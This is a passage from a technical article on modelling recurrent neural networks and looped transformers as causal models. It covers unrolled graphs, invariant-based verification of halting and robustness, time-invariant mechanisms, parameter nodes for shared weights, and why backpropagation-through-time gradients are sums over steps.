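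Next, they merge all the copies of each place after the starting list into one variable, whose value is that place's entire history. For the list 3, 2, 1, the first place has the history 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and the second has 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. Each place's value after two passes depends on the other's value after one pass, so the merged variables have arrows between them in both directions, although the original graph had no loops.

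Finally, they replace each history with the value it settles on, here 1, 2 and 3. These values are an equilibrium because another pass would leave the sorted list unchanged. The resulting model maps the unsorted list directly to the sorted one.

That is a good summary of what bubble sort does to a list, but it leaves out when an intervention happens and how long it lasts. Suppose an experimenter sets the first place to 5 after the first pass, either once or permanently:

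| Passes | No intervention | First place set to 5 once | First place held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |

If the final model computes each place from the starting list alone, setting its first place to 5 gives 5, 2, 3, which matches neither run.

The last stage replaces each history with its final value, so it also works only if every history settles. Bubble sort guarantees this, since a list of k elements is in order after at most k − 1 passes. The NOT pair from the first section cycles forever, so its histories have no final values.

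### Expressing "the network eventually halts"

The usual language of causal models makes it hard to express whether a run ever settles or halts. Its formulas describe particular variables after a particular intervention, for example "if c_2 is set to 4, s_5 is 0". Halpern and Peters show that such formulas can't distinguish between some infinite models.

They compare two models with the same infinite list of binary variables and no interventions. One allows every outcome in which only finitely many variables are 0, and the other allows every outcome in which only finitely many are 1. The models have no outcome in common, but the same formulas are true in both. This is because any formula is finite, so it contains only finitely many variables, and both models allow every combination of values for those.

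Suppose model A of the countdown network lets the counter start at any whole number from 1 upwards, while model B also allows −1, and both record only s. Every run in A halts, but B has one run in which s stays 0 forever. A formula that mentions only the first 1,000 steps can't distinguish this run from one that halts at step 1,001. The same is true for any other finite number of steps, so A and B satisfy the same formulas, even though "the network eventually halts" is true of every run in A but not in B. No finite formula in this language can express that statement, because it would have to mention infinitely many steps.

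The problem is smaller for models in which each context and intervention has only finitely many outcomes. Halpern and Peters cite their earlier proof that two such models are identical if they satisfy the same formulas. A network without random draws has one outcome for a given starting state and input sequence, so the full list of formulas does determine whether it halts. But the list is infinite, and a network whose s is 0 for the first million steps may still halt later.

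To prove that a network never halts, we need an argument about its rule. For example, the countdown that starts at −1 never reaches 0, because whenever c is below 0, it is still below 0 after the next step. An invariant is a statement, like "c is below 0", that is true at the start and stays true whenever the rule is applied.

### Proving something about every step

Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove that a system meets a requirement for every allowed input, face the same limit. The obvious method is to unroll a recurrent network and give the result to a feedforward network verifier. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, describe this method as sound, since the unrolled network is fully equivalent to the original up to the chosen number of steps. But unrolling to t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes to a network with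 n memory units (units whose values carry over to the next step). With 8 memory units and 180 steps, that is 1,432 extra nodes. In the worst case, the time to verify a feedforward network grows exponentially with its size.

Jacoby and colleagues use an invariant instead. Their example has one memory unit, which starts at 0. At each step, the network adds the input to the memory and replaces a negative result with 0:

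v_t = max(0, m_t + x_t), m_{t+1} = v_t

Here m_t is the memory at the start of step t, and v_t is the output. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and we want to know whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The proposed invariant is

m_t ≤ 3(t − 1)

The invariant is true at step 1, where both sides are 0. If it is true at step t, then m_t + x_t is at most 3(t − 1) + 3, which is 3t. Then v_t is also at most 3t, and since v_t becomes the next memory, the invariant is true at step t + 1. So the output at step 5 is at most 15 and can't reach 16.

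To automate this, Jacoby and colleagues build a "snapshot network", a single copy of the original in which the memory is an ordinary input. They add an input for the time t and require the memory to satisfy the invariant. A standard verifier then checks that the invariant still holds after one more step and that no allowed snapshot violates the requirement. The snapshot network has only one more node than the original, however many steps the question covers.

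Choosing the invariant is the hard part. A bound of 2(t − 1) is too tight, because an input of 3 at the first step breaks it. A bound of 4(t − 1) is valid but too loose. It allows a memory of 16 at step 5, so the snapshot network could output 19, which the real network can never produce. With one memory unit, the program uses binary search to look for a suitable slope. With several units in a layer, each unit's bound can depend on the others, so the program uses an optimizer to find all the slopes together.

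Jacoby and colleagues compared their tool with RNSVerify, which uses unrolling, on a small speaker-recognition network. For a question about 180 steps, their tool took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify hadn't finished after 24 hours. They then tested six larger networks of about 220 neurons each on 2,850 questions about runs of 2 to 20 steps. Each question was whether small changes to the input could make the second most likely speaker overtake the most likely one. The tool proved that this was impossible in 1,919 cases (67%) and reached no conclusion in the other 931. The median time was 5.39 seconds.

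The speedup is impressive, but the test was easier than real speech recognition. Each original input stayed the same at every step, and the networks had at most 8 memory units per layer. When a result is inconclusive, the network may still be safe, and a better invariant might prove it.

The tool proved less as runs became longer, because its bounds grow with time even when the memory doesn't. Suppose the network in the example halves its memory before adding the input, so that v_t = max(0, 0.5m_t + x_t). The tightest bound of the form α(t − 1) is still 3(t − 1), which allows a memory of 537 at step 180. But the memory never exceeds 6, since half of 6 plus an input of 3 is 6 again. The constant bound m_t ≤ 6 is an invariant, so it proves that the output never reaches 7, which no finite unrolled graph could show by itself.

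### More recent verification methods

Newer methods handle more detail but still have difficulty with long runs. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) calculates bounds through the unrolled network by replacing each nonlinear function with two straight lines that enclose it. For the function max(0, v), with v between −2 and 2, the lines allow an output as high as 1 when v is 0, although the true output is 0. This error enters the next step and can grow in later steps.

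When the bounds are too loose to prove anything, Lin and Hong split a unit's range at 0 and examine the two halves separately. The function max(0, v) is a straight line on each half, so the error at that unit disappears. They tested this on images that the network read as sequences. For each of 50 images, they increased the allowed disturbance until the basic method failed, then checked whether splitting could still prove that the network's answer would not change. For networks with 64 hidden units, it succeeded this often:

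| Sequence length | Successes with max(0, v), of 50 | Successes with tanh, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

Part of the decline comes from the limit on splits, which stayed the same while the number of steps grew. Raising it might allow more proofs, but each additional split can double the number of cases to check.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculate the exact set of states that a network can reach, without building an unrolled network. They can also work backward from an unsafe region to find every starting state that leads there. Their main example models two carts connected by springs, together with a controller, using 12 memory units and five steps. The description of the set needs a two-valued variable for every unit whose input might be either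 positive or negative. The example needed 3 of these variables at step 2 and 9 at step 5. The description therefore still grows with the number of steps, and the safety guarantee ends at the last step. Zhang and Xu can limit the growth by accepting a larger, approximate set.

Another option is to replace the network with a finite-state machine, which makes questions about runs of unlimited length easier to answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that existing methods for this scale exponentially with hidden state size, so they suit only small networks.

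Better algorithms can't remove the limit entirely. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every state-space model, whether some input sequence leads it to an accepting state. The problem becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length or the model stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. Even then, it is NP-complete or harder, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

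## What does it mean that every step uses the same mechanism?

The invariants in the previous section work because a recurrent network applies the same rule at every step. The unrolled graph doesn't show this. Suppose the graph is h_0 → h_1 → h_2 → h_3 and the state is a single bit. A step that depends on the bit must either keep it or flip it. The graph allows all eight combinations of keeping and flipping over three steps, but only two use the same function at every step.

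The formal definitions also allow the mechanism to change between steps. *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* gives every variable a separate function at every time step, so using the same function throughout (f_1 = f_2 = … = f_T) is an extra assumption. If it holds, the transition function is a time-invariant mechanism.

### Recording the equality

A template, such as the two-slice template of a dynamic Bayesian network, can record that every step uses the same mechanism. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, call a similar template a window graph. A window graph shows only as many time points as the delays require, and it describes the whole process if the mechanism never changes. A template with only arrows specifies that the arrows repeat, but it must also include the equations or probabilities to specify that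 the mechanism repeats.

Plate notation draws a box, called a plate, around part of a graph, with the number of copies in the corner. A box marked T around x → y stands for T copies of x → y. All the copies share any parameter drawn outside the box, while each has its own version of a parameter drawn inside. Plates suit repetitions that don't affect one another, such as separate runs. A basic plate cannot show the arrow from h_{t-1} to h_t within a run, because that arrow connects one copy to the next.

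The clearest way to state that every step uses the same mechanism is to write h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t; W) for every t from 1 to T, with no subscript on f or W. *CITS* (Biswas, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) does this for recordings of neurons, with one function per neuron and no time index on the function. The equation still doesn't show what happens if someone changes W, which is easier to represent with a parameter node.

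### What the equality makes possible

Suppose a state can be 0, 1 or 2, and we observe only where runs end after two steps. Runs that start at 0 end at 1, and runs that start at 1 end at 2. If the two steps can use different functions, a run that starts at 2 could end in any of the three states. If they use the same function, that function must send 0 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, so a run that starts at 2 ends at 0.

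Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, prove a more general result for a task whose correct answers form a cycle through n states. A learner sees the answers for all states but one. With 2,311 states, at least three quarters of the possible step counts from 2,310 upwards leave only the correct answer for the missing state.

Using the same function at every step can also make some computations impossible, and which ones depends on how much the state can hold. For example, no function of a single bit flips that bit when applied twice. Adding a second bit to the state solves this, because the second bit can record whether the first step has happened, so that the first bit flips only at the second step. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) cites a stronger result, that a single artificial neuron that repeatedly takes its own growing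 output as input can simulate any feedforward circuit that uses the same nonlinear function.

A shared rule also leaves fewer parameters to learn. The matrix U of an Elman network with 1,000 units has a million weights. Separate matrices for 100 steps would have 100 million in total.

It can also reduce the number of training examples. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a rule that reads a text, adds one symbol and repeats this T times. The last symbol is the answer. If one of N candidate rules is correct, the learner can pick any candidate that fits all the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its answers are wrong at a rate of at most ε if the number of examples is at least

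(2/ε)(log N + log(1/δ))

With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 200 examples are enough, however large T is. If each of 100 steps could use a different candidate, there would be 1,000^100 combinations, and the formula would give about 13,900 examples.

For infinite families of rules, the benefit of sharing a rule across steps depends on whether the examples include the intermediate symbols. If they do, every step of every example is evidence about the same rule. Earlier work by Malach gave each step its own rule and needed a number of examples proportional to T. Joshi and colleagues show that with a shared rule and visible intermediate symbols, the number grows at most with the logarithm of T, for families of limited complexity. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that it need not grow with T at all.

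If the learner sees only final answers, sharing one mechanism across steps may help very little. Joshi and colleagues construct families of rules for which the number of examples needed still grows in proportion to T. Hanneke and colleagues show that almost any growth rate between constant and proportional to T can occur, depending on the family.

A shared mechanism allows predictions beyond the horizon. If h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} at every step, a run that starts at h_0 = 10 reaches 3.49 at step 10. If f_2 could differ from f_1, we could not infer anything about the second step from the first. Such predictions are safe if f comes from the program's code. If we estimated f from data, the predictions also depend on which states the data covered, because runs in which h stays below 5 are weak evidence about f at h = 50.

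### The same rule can produce different distributions

Let h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + e_t, where h_0 = 0 and each e_t is independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance v_t of the state follows

v_t = 0.81v_{t-1} + 1

Without intervention, the variance of h_t is 1 at step 1, 1.81 at step 2, 2.47 at step 3 and 4.62 at step 10, and it approaches 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The mechanism is the same at every step, so setting h_{t-1} to 2 always gives h_t a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 1.

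The normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5.26 is the stationary distribution of this network. If we draw h_0 from it, every later state has the same distribution. Some time-invariant mechanisms have no stationary distribution. Butler and colleagues give the example of a random walk, Y_t = Y_{t-1} + e_t, whose variance keeps growing.

A distribution can also stay the same while the mechanism changes. In the table, every row except the first starts from the stationary distribution. In the last row, the noise has variance 5.26 instead of 1 when the weight is 0.

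| Weight on h_{t-1} | Same graph at each step | Same function | Same distribution of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9, from h_0 = 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternates between 0.9 and −0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alternates between 0.9 and 0 | No | No | Yes |

If every step uses the same function, every step also has the same graph. This is the only case in which one of the properties guarantees another. The distribution of a single state doesn't distinguish the networks in the last three rows, but an intervention does. If we set h_{t-1} to 2, h_t averages 1.8 when the weight is 0.9, −1.8 when the weight is −0.9, and 0 when the weight is 0.

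Steps with the same function can play different roles in a task. In the recurrent counting networks of Grant and colleagues, for example, the network uses one rule for both reading and responding, and the state and input determine whether the count goes up or down. Conversely, steps with different functions can play the same role. Suppose odd steps replace h with −h − 1 and even steps replace it with −h + 1. Starting from 0, the states are −1, 2, −3 and 4. Every step increases the count by one, but odd steps store it as a negative number.

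### What "causal stationarity" assumes

Researchers who infer causes from time series often assume causal stationarity, which *On Efficient Adjustment* defines as each causal relation having the same effect at every time step. The full assumption is necessary only for a single series, such as sensor readings from one factory or one intensive-care patient. Each time point then provides one observation, which is too little to estimate how that step works. Researchers therefore have to combine the steps, which makes sense only if they work alike. With records from many patients, each time point has many observations, so it is enough for the arrows to stay the same over the relevant period, even if the functions change.

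A constant mechanism doesn't always produce a constant effect. Let y_t = c_{t-1}x_{t-1}, where c starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step. Neither rule ever changes, but raising x by 1 at the previous step raises y by 4 at step 5 and by 9 at step 10. Butler and colleagues avoid this problem by defining causal stationarity to require that each variable have the same probability distribution at every step, given its direct causes. The example meets this condition if the graph includes c, but without c the mechanism for y appears to change at every step.

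Other papers use the same name for a weaker condition. *Discovering Mixtures of Structural Causal Models from Time Series Data* (2023) gives a definition from Runge (2018), under which two variables joined by an arrow must be statistically dependent at every step, given the rest of the history. The strength of the effect can then vary over time, as *Sensor data-driven analysis for identification of causal relationships* (2023) points out.

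This definition doesn't suit a network without random draws. If the history includes the earlier states and all the inputs, h_{t-2} and x_{t-1} already determine h_{t-1}. Then h_{t-1} adds no information about h_t, so the two count as independent even though the program computes h_t from h_{t-1}.

Outside computers, the mechanism often changes between steps. Srinivasan and colleagues study surgery, in which each stage has its own variables and causal relations. Surgeons may also return to an earlier stage to correct a mistake, so an intervention can change which stages follow. If researchers know when the causal structure changed, *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (2018) suggests analyzing the periods before and after separately. If they don't, they can use the method in *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which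 repeatedly divides the series into periods and looks for one causal graph in each.

*TCD-Arena* (2026) tests discovery methods on simulated series that violate the assumption. In some series, only the strengths of existing effects change, while in others the whole graph changes. When the graph changes, the benchmark counts an arrow as real if it existed at any time. An unrolled graph doesn't need this convention because it can include an arrow at some steps and omit it at others.

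A recurrent network with fixed weights uses the same mechanism at every step, but omitting part of the hidden state from the graph can make the mechanism appear to change, as omitting c did. If the network keeps training while it runs, the transition function does change. Including the weights in the state restores a single mechanism, as long as the training rule stays the same.

### When the rule depends on the step number

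Some looped transformers use the same block of layers at every pass but give it information about the pass number. In one set of experiments, Xue and colleagues add a different learned vector to the state before each pass. *LoopMTP* (2026) appends the pass number to the data and normalizes the data separately for each pass. The rule, as a function of the state and input alone, therefore differs from pass to pass.

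Making the step number k a variable restores a single mechanism:

k_t = k_{t-1} + 1

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, k_t)

F(h, x, k) gives the same result as f_k(h, x). Suppose odd steps double h and even steps add 3. Starting from 1, the states are 2, 5 and 10. If we set the counter k_2 to 1, step 2 doubles h, so h_2 is 4. The counter then goes up by 1, so k_3 is 2 and step 3 adds 3, which gives 7. If we change only the number that the rule receives at step 2, and not the counter, h_2 is still 4, but step 3 doubles it as usual and gives 8. To represent both interventions, the graph needs one node for the counter and another for the number that the rule receives.

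The same method can combine any list of functions into a single F, even 100 unrelated blocks of layers, because F can use k to look up the right block. But this F has as many weights as the separate blocks combined, evidence about step 1 doesn't help with step 2, and nothing specifies what happens at step 101. The benefits of a shared mechanism depend on how much of F stays the same when k changes.

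In the experiments by Xue and colleagues, the passes share everything except one learned vector each, so a pass beyond those used in training has no vector. *LoopSight* (2026), which describes a looped model for images, avoids this problem with a formula that defines a value for every pass. The value approaches a learned limit as the pass number grows, so late passes use almost the same function.

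*LoopFormer* (2026) and *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) give the block a time between 0 and 1 and a step size. If the steps are evenly spaced, the second pass starts at time 0.25 in a run of four passes and at 0.125 in a run of eight. The graph for four passes is therefore not the first half of the graph for eight. An exact graph that covers both needs a node for the planned number of passes, with an arrow to every pass. In *LoopSight*, what a pass receives doesn't depend on the planned number of passes.

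Xue and colleagues tested whether identical passes matter in practice. They trained looped transformers on a puzzle that requires following four links backward through a sequence. When each pass had its own vector, accuracy on sequences like those in training leveled off at about 2 passes, while accuracy on a different kind of sequence kept improving up to about 36. Models without the vectors showed the same pattern. They conclude that the improvement doesn't depend on strictly identical passes. Their theorem about cycles requires identical steps, so it may not explain the improvement.

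Whether the mechanism is constant also depends on what counts as a step. If each pass through the 12-layer core of a Huginn-style model is a step, every step in the core uses the same function. If each layer is a step, the function changes from layer to layer and repeats every 12 steps.

### Are the mechanisms independent?

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) states a principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another. For example, Austria and Switzerland have weather stations at different altitudes, but altitude should affect temperature in much the same way in both countries.

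The steps of a recurrent network are not independent mechanisms in the informational sense, because anyone who knows f_1 also knows f_2. Schölkopf and colleagues propose testing for this kind of independence by checking that compressing the mechanisms' descriptions together saves no space. For a network with a million 16-bit weights and 100 steps, separate descriptions take 1.6 billion bits, while a joint description takes 16 million bits plus a short instruction to repeat it.

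*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) suggests that if two variables follow the same complex rule, a further causal link should explain the similarity. In a recurrent network, that link is the stored weights, which every step uses, so an unrolled graph without a node for them leaves out a common cause.

This argument works only if the rule is complex. Two people who write down the same 1,000 binary digits seem to have agreed on them beforehand, unless the digits are those of π, which both may have thought of independently. Similarly, two steps might both copy an old value by coincidence, but two steps with the same million trained weights almost certainly have a common source.

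One can also apply the principle only to different mechanisms, not to repetitions of the same one. *Causal de Finetti* (2022) considers an endless sequence of pairs (X, Y) whose order doesn't affect their probabilities. Under certain independence conditions, all the pairs share two mechanisms, one for how X arises and one for how Y depends on X, and each mechanism is governed by its own hidden variable, independent of the other. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the steps of a run, because their order matters. A trained network may also fail this narrower version, because training adjusts all the weights together, so the weights of one unit may well carry information about those of another.

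The other part of the principle, that changing one mechanism leaves the rest alone, is often called modularity. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001) argues that some causal systems lack it. *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* (Pearl, 2007) quotes her later example of a carburetor, in which several causal laws depend on the shape of the same chamber. Changing one law requires redesigning the chamber, which changes the others too. A recurrent network resembles the carburetor, since changing a stored weight to alter step 3 also alters all the other steps.

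Pearl replies that one can override an equation without changing its parameters. For example, two falling objects have accelerations a_1 = g and a_2 = g. Catching the first sets a_1 to 0, but gravity stays the same and the second keeps falling. In the carburetor, a flow regulator could set the flow of gas without changing the chamber.

The steps of a recurrent network share a stored weight, but an experimenter can still replace their equations one at a time. An activation intervention overrides the equation for one step and leaves the weight alone. An experimenter can also program a single step to use a different weight. With h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} and h_0 = 10, the first three states are 9, 8.1 and 7.29. If step 2 alone uses a weight of 0.5, they are 9, 4.5 and 4.05.

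Pearl also defends interventions that nobody can carry out, because they define quantities that researchers may be able to calculate from other experiments. Interventions on a network rarely need this defense, because the program can carry them out exactly. Pearl's defense assumes that overriding one equation leaves the others unchanged. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) lists this as a separate assumption called interventional invariance. The assumption holds if the weights are fixed, but if the network keeps training while it runs, changing an activation can change the next weight update and therefore the rule at later steps.

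Cartwright's objection still matters for changes that people make in practice. She argues that anyone evaluating a policy usually wants to know what would happen if it were really put in place, including its side effects. Developers who retrain a network are in a similar position, because changing the stored weights changes every step at once.

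## What happens in the graph when a shared weight is changed?

Changing a shared weight replaces the equation at every step that uses it, while setting an activation replaces the equation at one step. A network with one unit and one weight is enough to compare the two. Its rule is

h_t = a·h_{t-1}

Here a is a weight, not the unit called a in earlier sections. The network starts at h_0 = 1 with a = 0.5 and runs for three steps.

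| Step | No change | h_1 set to 1 | a set to 1 | a set to 1 at step 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Setting h_1 to 1 removes the arrow into h_1, and the old rule still halves the state at each later step. Setting a to 1 leaves every arrow in place but makes each state equal to the previous one instead of half of it.

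In this run, setting h_1, h_2 and h_3 all to 1 would give the same values as changing the weight. But if the run starts at 2, changing the weight gives 2 at every step, while the fixed activations stay at 1, so no fixed list of activations reproduces the weight change for every starting state.

### A node for the weight

In the unrolled graphs so far, the weight is only a number inside each equation, such as the 0.5 in h_1 = 0.5h_0. To represent it as a variable, we add a parameter node, a, with an arrow into each of h_1, h_2 and h_3. Each equation then has two inputs, the weight and the previous state.

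With this node, the graph is exact for weight interventions too. The earlier proof by induction still works if we also treat a as a value fixed before step 1. The graph and the network then agree up to the horizon for any value of a combined with any activation intervention.

The proof assumes that the weight doesn't change during the run and that the graph has an arrow for every use of it. Some uses are easy to miss. For example, many language models use one matrix both to turn words into vectors and to score possible next words, so a node for that matrix needs arrows to both computations.

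The graph can have a node for each weight or a single node, W, for all of them. Separate nodes show which units each weight affects directly, but Elman's network with 1,000 units would need a million nodes for U alone. Merging the weights does less harm than merging units into one hidden state, because the weights are the same in every run, so an experimenter can change one weight and copy the values of the others.

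Setting a weight fixes the rule for computing the states, but not the states themselves. *Do Finetti* (2024) makes a similar point about repeated random observations, where fixing the parameters fixes only their distributions.

Statisticians and AI researchers already use such nodes. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give every ordinary variable in a causal model a "mechanism variable" that determines how that variable depends on its causes. Their example is a mouse that goes left or right to look for cheese, on ice that sometimes makes it slip. The mouse can learn to go the other way if an experimenter moves the cheese in every trial, but it has no chance to adapt if the cheese moves in only one. Kenton and colleagues describe moving the cheese in every trial as an intervention on a mechanism, which acts as a soft intervention across all time steps.

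Their models have exactly one mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, so h_1, h_2 and h_3 would have one each. For a shared weight, we can combine these mechanism variables with the parameter node. The stored weight a then has arrows to three copies, a_1, a_2 and a_3, each with the equation a_t = a and an arrow to the state that uses it. Setting a is a tied change, which changes all three steps, while setting a_2 is an untied change, which changes only step 2 and gives the last column of the table.

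Whether the shared weight a needs causes of its own in the graph depends on the question. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), mechanism nodes have no causes in an earlier version by the statistician Philip Dawid, while newer versions let a second causal model determine them. For a trained network with fixed weights, a node without causes is enough. To ask how different training data would have changed the network, we need arrows from the data to the weights.

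### Edits that depend on the old rule

Without a parameter node, changing a to 1 is a soft intervention on three variables at once, because it replaces each variable's equation with h_t = h_{t-1}. This describes the weight change correctly when it is the only intervention, but causes problems when combined with others.

Suppose an experimenter holds h_2 at 0 and changes the stored weight to 1. In the program, the order of these two actions doesn't matter, and the states are 1, 0 and 0. In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, a later soft intervention on a variable overwrites an earlier one. If the weight change comes second, it replaces h_2 = 0 with h_2 = h_1, so the graph gives 1, 1 and 1. With a parameter node, the two interventions have different targets, a and h_2, so the graph gives the correct states, 1, 0 and 0, in either order.

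The parameter node also helps with runs of unlimited length. Geiger and colleagues limit soft interventions to finitely many variables, but changing a weight in an infinite unrolled graph replaces the equations of infinitely many variables. With a parameter node, the same change intervenes on only one variable.

Some weight edits make the new mechanism depend on the old one, unlike an edit that sets a to 1. For example, an experimenter might double a weight, and a step of training adds a small amount to it. Geiger and colleagues call such an operation an interventional, a function that takes the old mechanisms and returns new ones. Hard and soft interventions are special cases in which the result does not depend on the old mechanism. Geiger and colleagues compare interventionals with the "parametric" interventions that Eberhardt and Scheines (2006) studied in *Interventions and Causal Inference*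 as an alternative to assigning a variable's value at random.

Unlike setting a weight to 1, doubling it gives a result that depends on its old value. Doubling a gives 1 if a was 0.5, but 1.6 if it was 0.8. Doubling a twice multiplies it by four, whereas setting it to 1 twice is the same as setting it once. Order also matters, since doubling a and then setting it to 1 gives 1, but the reverse order gives 2. For one network with known weights, any single edit amounts to setting the parameter node to a known number. The difference between setting and doubling matters when the same edit is applied to several networks, or several edits to the same network.

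### Changing one copy or all of them

With separate copies of the weight, the final state is

h_3 = a_1·a_2·a_3·h_0

The table shows what happens when we change some of the copies from 0.5 to 1.

| Copies changed | h_3 | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0 |
| Any one | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Any two | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| All three | 1 | 0.875 |

Changing each of the three copies alone raises the output by 0.125, for a total of 0.375. This is less than half of the 0.875 rise that the real weight change produces. The rest comes from changing the copies together. Changing two copies raises the output by 0.375, which is 0.125 more than the sum of their separate rises. The three pairs therefore add another 0.375. The remaining 0.125 appears only when all three copies change.

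For T steps, a starting state of 1 and a change of d in the weight, the rise is

(a + d)^T − a^T = T·a^{T−1}·d + [T(T − 1)/2]·a^{T−2}·d² + … + d^T

The first term is the sum of the effects of changing each copy alone, the second comes from pairs of copies, and the last comes from all T copies together. With the same change from 0.5 to 1, the first term is 43% of the rise for three steps but only about 1% for ten.

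The interactions can also cancel the separate effects. Suppose a is 1 and the network runs for two steps. Changing only one copy to −1 turns the final state from 1 to −1. Changing both leaves it at 1, because the two sign changes cancel. Someone who tested the copies separately would find two large effects, although changing the shared weight has no effect on the final state.

The opposite can happen in a network that stores the largest value so far, h_t = max(h_{t-1}, w), with h_0 = 0 and w = 1. Setting any one of the three copies of w to 0 leaves h_3 at 1, because the other two steps still supply the 1. Setting the stored weight to 0 makes h_3 0. Testing one copy at a time can therefore miss a weight that the output depends on completely.

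Changing a shared weight can also affect some steps more than others. In the first network, changing *a* makes no difference at a step where the previous state is 0. In a real network, the state can change what a shared block does. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a looped transformer to follow links from node to node in a graph, and found that the same model advanced mainly one node per pass in one case and two in another.

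### Why the gradient is a sum

Training changes weights in small steps, for which the interactions between copies almost disappear. If a goes from 0.5 to 0.51 in all three copies, the output rises by 0.00765. Changing one copy at a time raises it by 0.0025 each time, or 0.0075 in total.

A gradient describes the limit of very small changes. It lists how fast the output, or the error, changes with each weight. To find it for a tied weight, first treat the copies as separate variables. The chain rule of calculus gives

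dh_3/da = ∂h_3/∂a_1·da_1/da + ∂h_3/∂a_2·da_2/da + ∂h_3/∂a_3·da_3/da

Each copy equals a, so da_1/da, da_2/da and da_3/da are all 1. The derivative of h_3 with respect to a is therefore the sum of the gradients for the copies. Here ∂h_3/∂a_1 is a_2·a_3 = 0.25, and the other two are also 0.25, so the total is 0.75. Differentiating h_3 = a³ directly gives 3a², which is also 0.75 when a is 0.5.

The same argument works for any differentiable recurrent network and any number of weights. In *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marschall, Cho and Savin (2019) write w^(s) for the use of the weights at step s and get the full gradient by adding up the effects of every use.

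Backpropagation through time computes this sum efficiently. *Dive into Deep Learning's* chapter *Backpropagation Through Time* credits the name to Werbos (1990). The program first runs the network forward and stores the states. It then works backward from the end, keeping track of how strongly the output depends on each state. In the example:

| Step | Effect of h_t on h_3 | Previous state, h_{t-1} | Gradient for this copy |
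|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each gradient in the last column is the product of the two numbers before it. The program adds these gradients and uses the total to update the one stored weight. Updating each copy by its own gradient would usually make the copies unequal. For example, with the rule h_t = a·h_{t-1} + 1, the gradients over two steps are 0.5 for the first copy and 1.5 for the second. Separate updates would produce a feedforward network whose layers have different weights, and no single recurrent rule would match it.

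The sum of gradients fails for large changes because it leaves out every interaction between copies. For the change from 0.5 to 1, it predicts that h_3 rises by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, but the actual rise is 0.875. The predicted rise equals the sum of the single-copy rises only because h_3 is linear in each copy. In a network with a nonlinear function at each step, the gradient can give the wrong result even for a large change to one copy.

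The gradient accurately predicts the effect of changing a weight only if the change is small enough, and how small depends on the number of steps. If a goes from 1 to 1.01, the gradient's prediction is nearly right for three steps. Over 100 steps, it predicts a rise of 1 in the output, but the output rises by 1.70.

### Splitting the gradient by step

The total gradient is a sum, so opposite effects can cancel out. If increasing a weight raises the error through its early uses and lowers it by the same amount through its late uses, the total gradient is zero.

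*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses the separate terms to study how training examples affect a model. An existing method, TracIn, estimates how much training on one example helps with another by checking whether their gradients point in similar directions. The paper splits TracIn's score into one part per pass through the looped block, and the parts add up exactly to the original score.

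They applied it to a 328-million-parameter chat model on grade-school math problems. The last pass usually contributed at least half of the total influence, whether the model ran for a few passes or as many as 16. They suggest that the model may keep a hidden count of its passes that indicates when it has reached the last few.

A much simpler possible explanation is that old effects fade at a steady rate, since any network in which this happens gives a similar pattern. For example, the network h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + w has no counter. The last use of w contributes 1 to the gradient, the one before it 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, so the last use supplies 53% of the total after 4 steps and just over 50% after 16. Kaissis and colleagues also note that accuracy stopped improving after four passes, but this would happen too if the state had settled by then.

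Comparing passes can also mislead because many programs save memory by stopping the backward calculation after a fixed number of steps. This sets the contribution of every earlier step to exactly zero, even if that step affected the result. In the three-step example, stopping after one step back would give a gradient of 0.25 instead of 0.75. Kaissis and colleagues trained the chat model with such a limit but removed it for their analysis.

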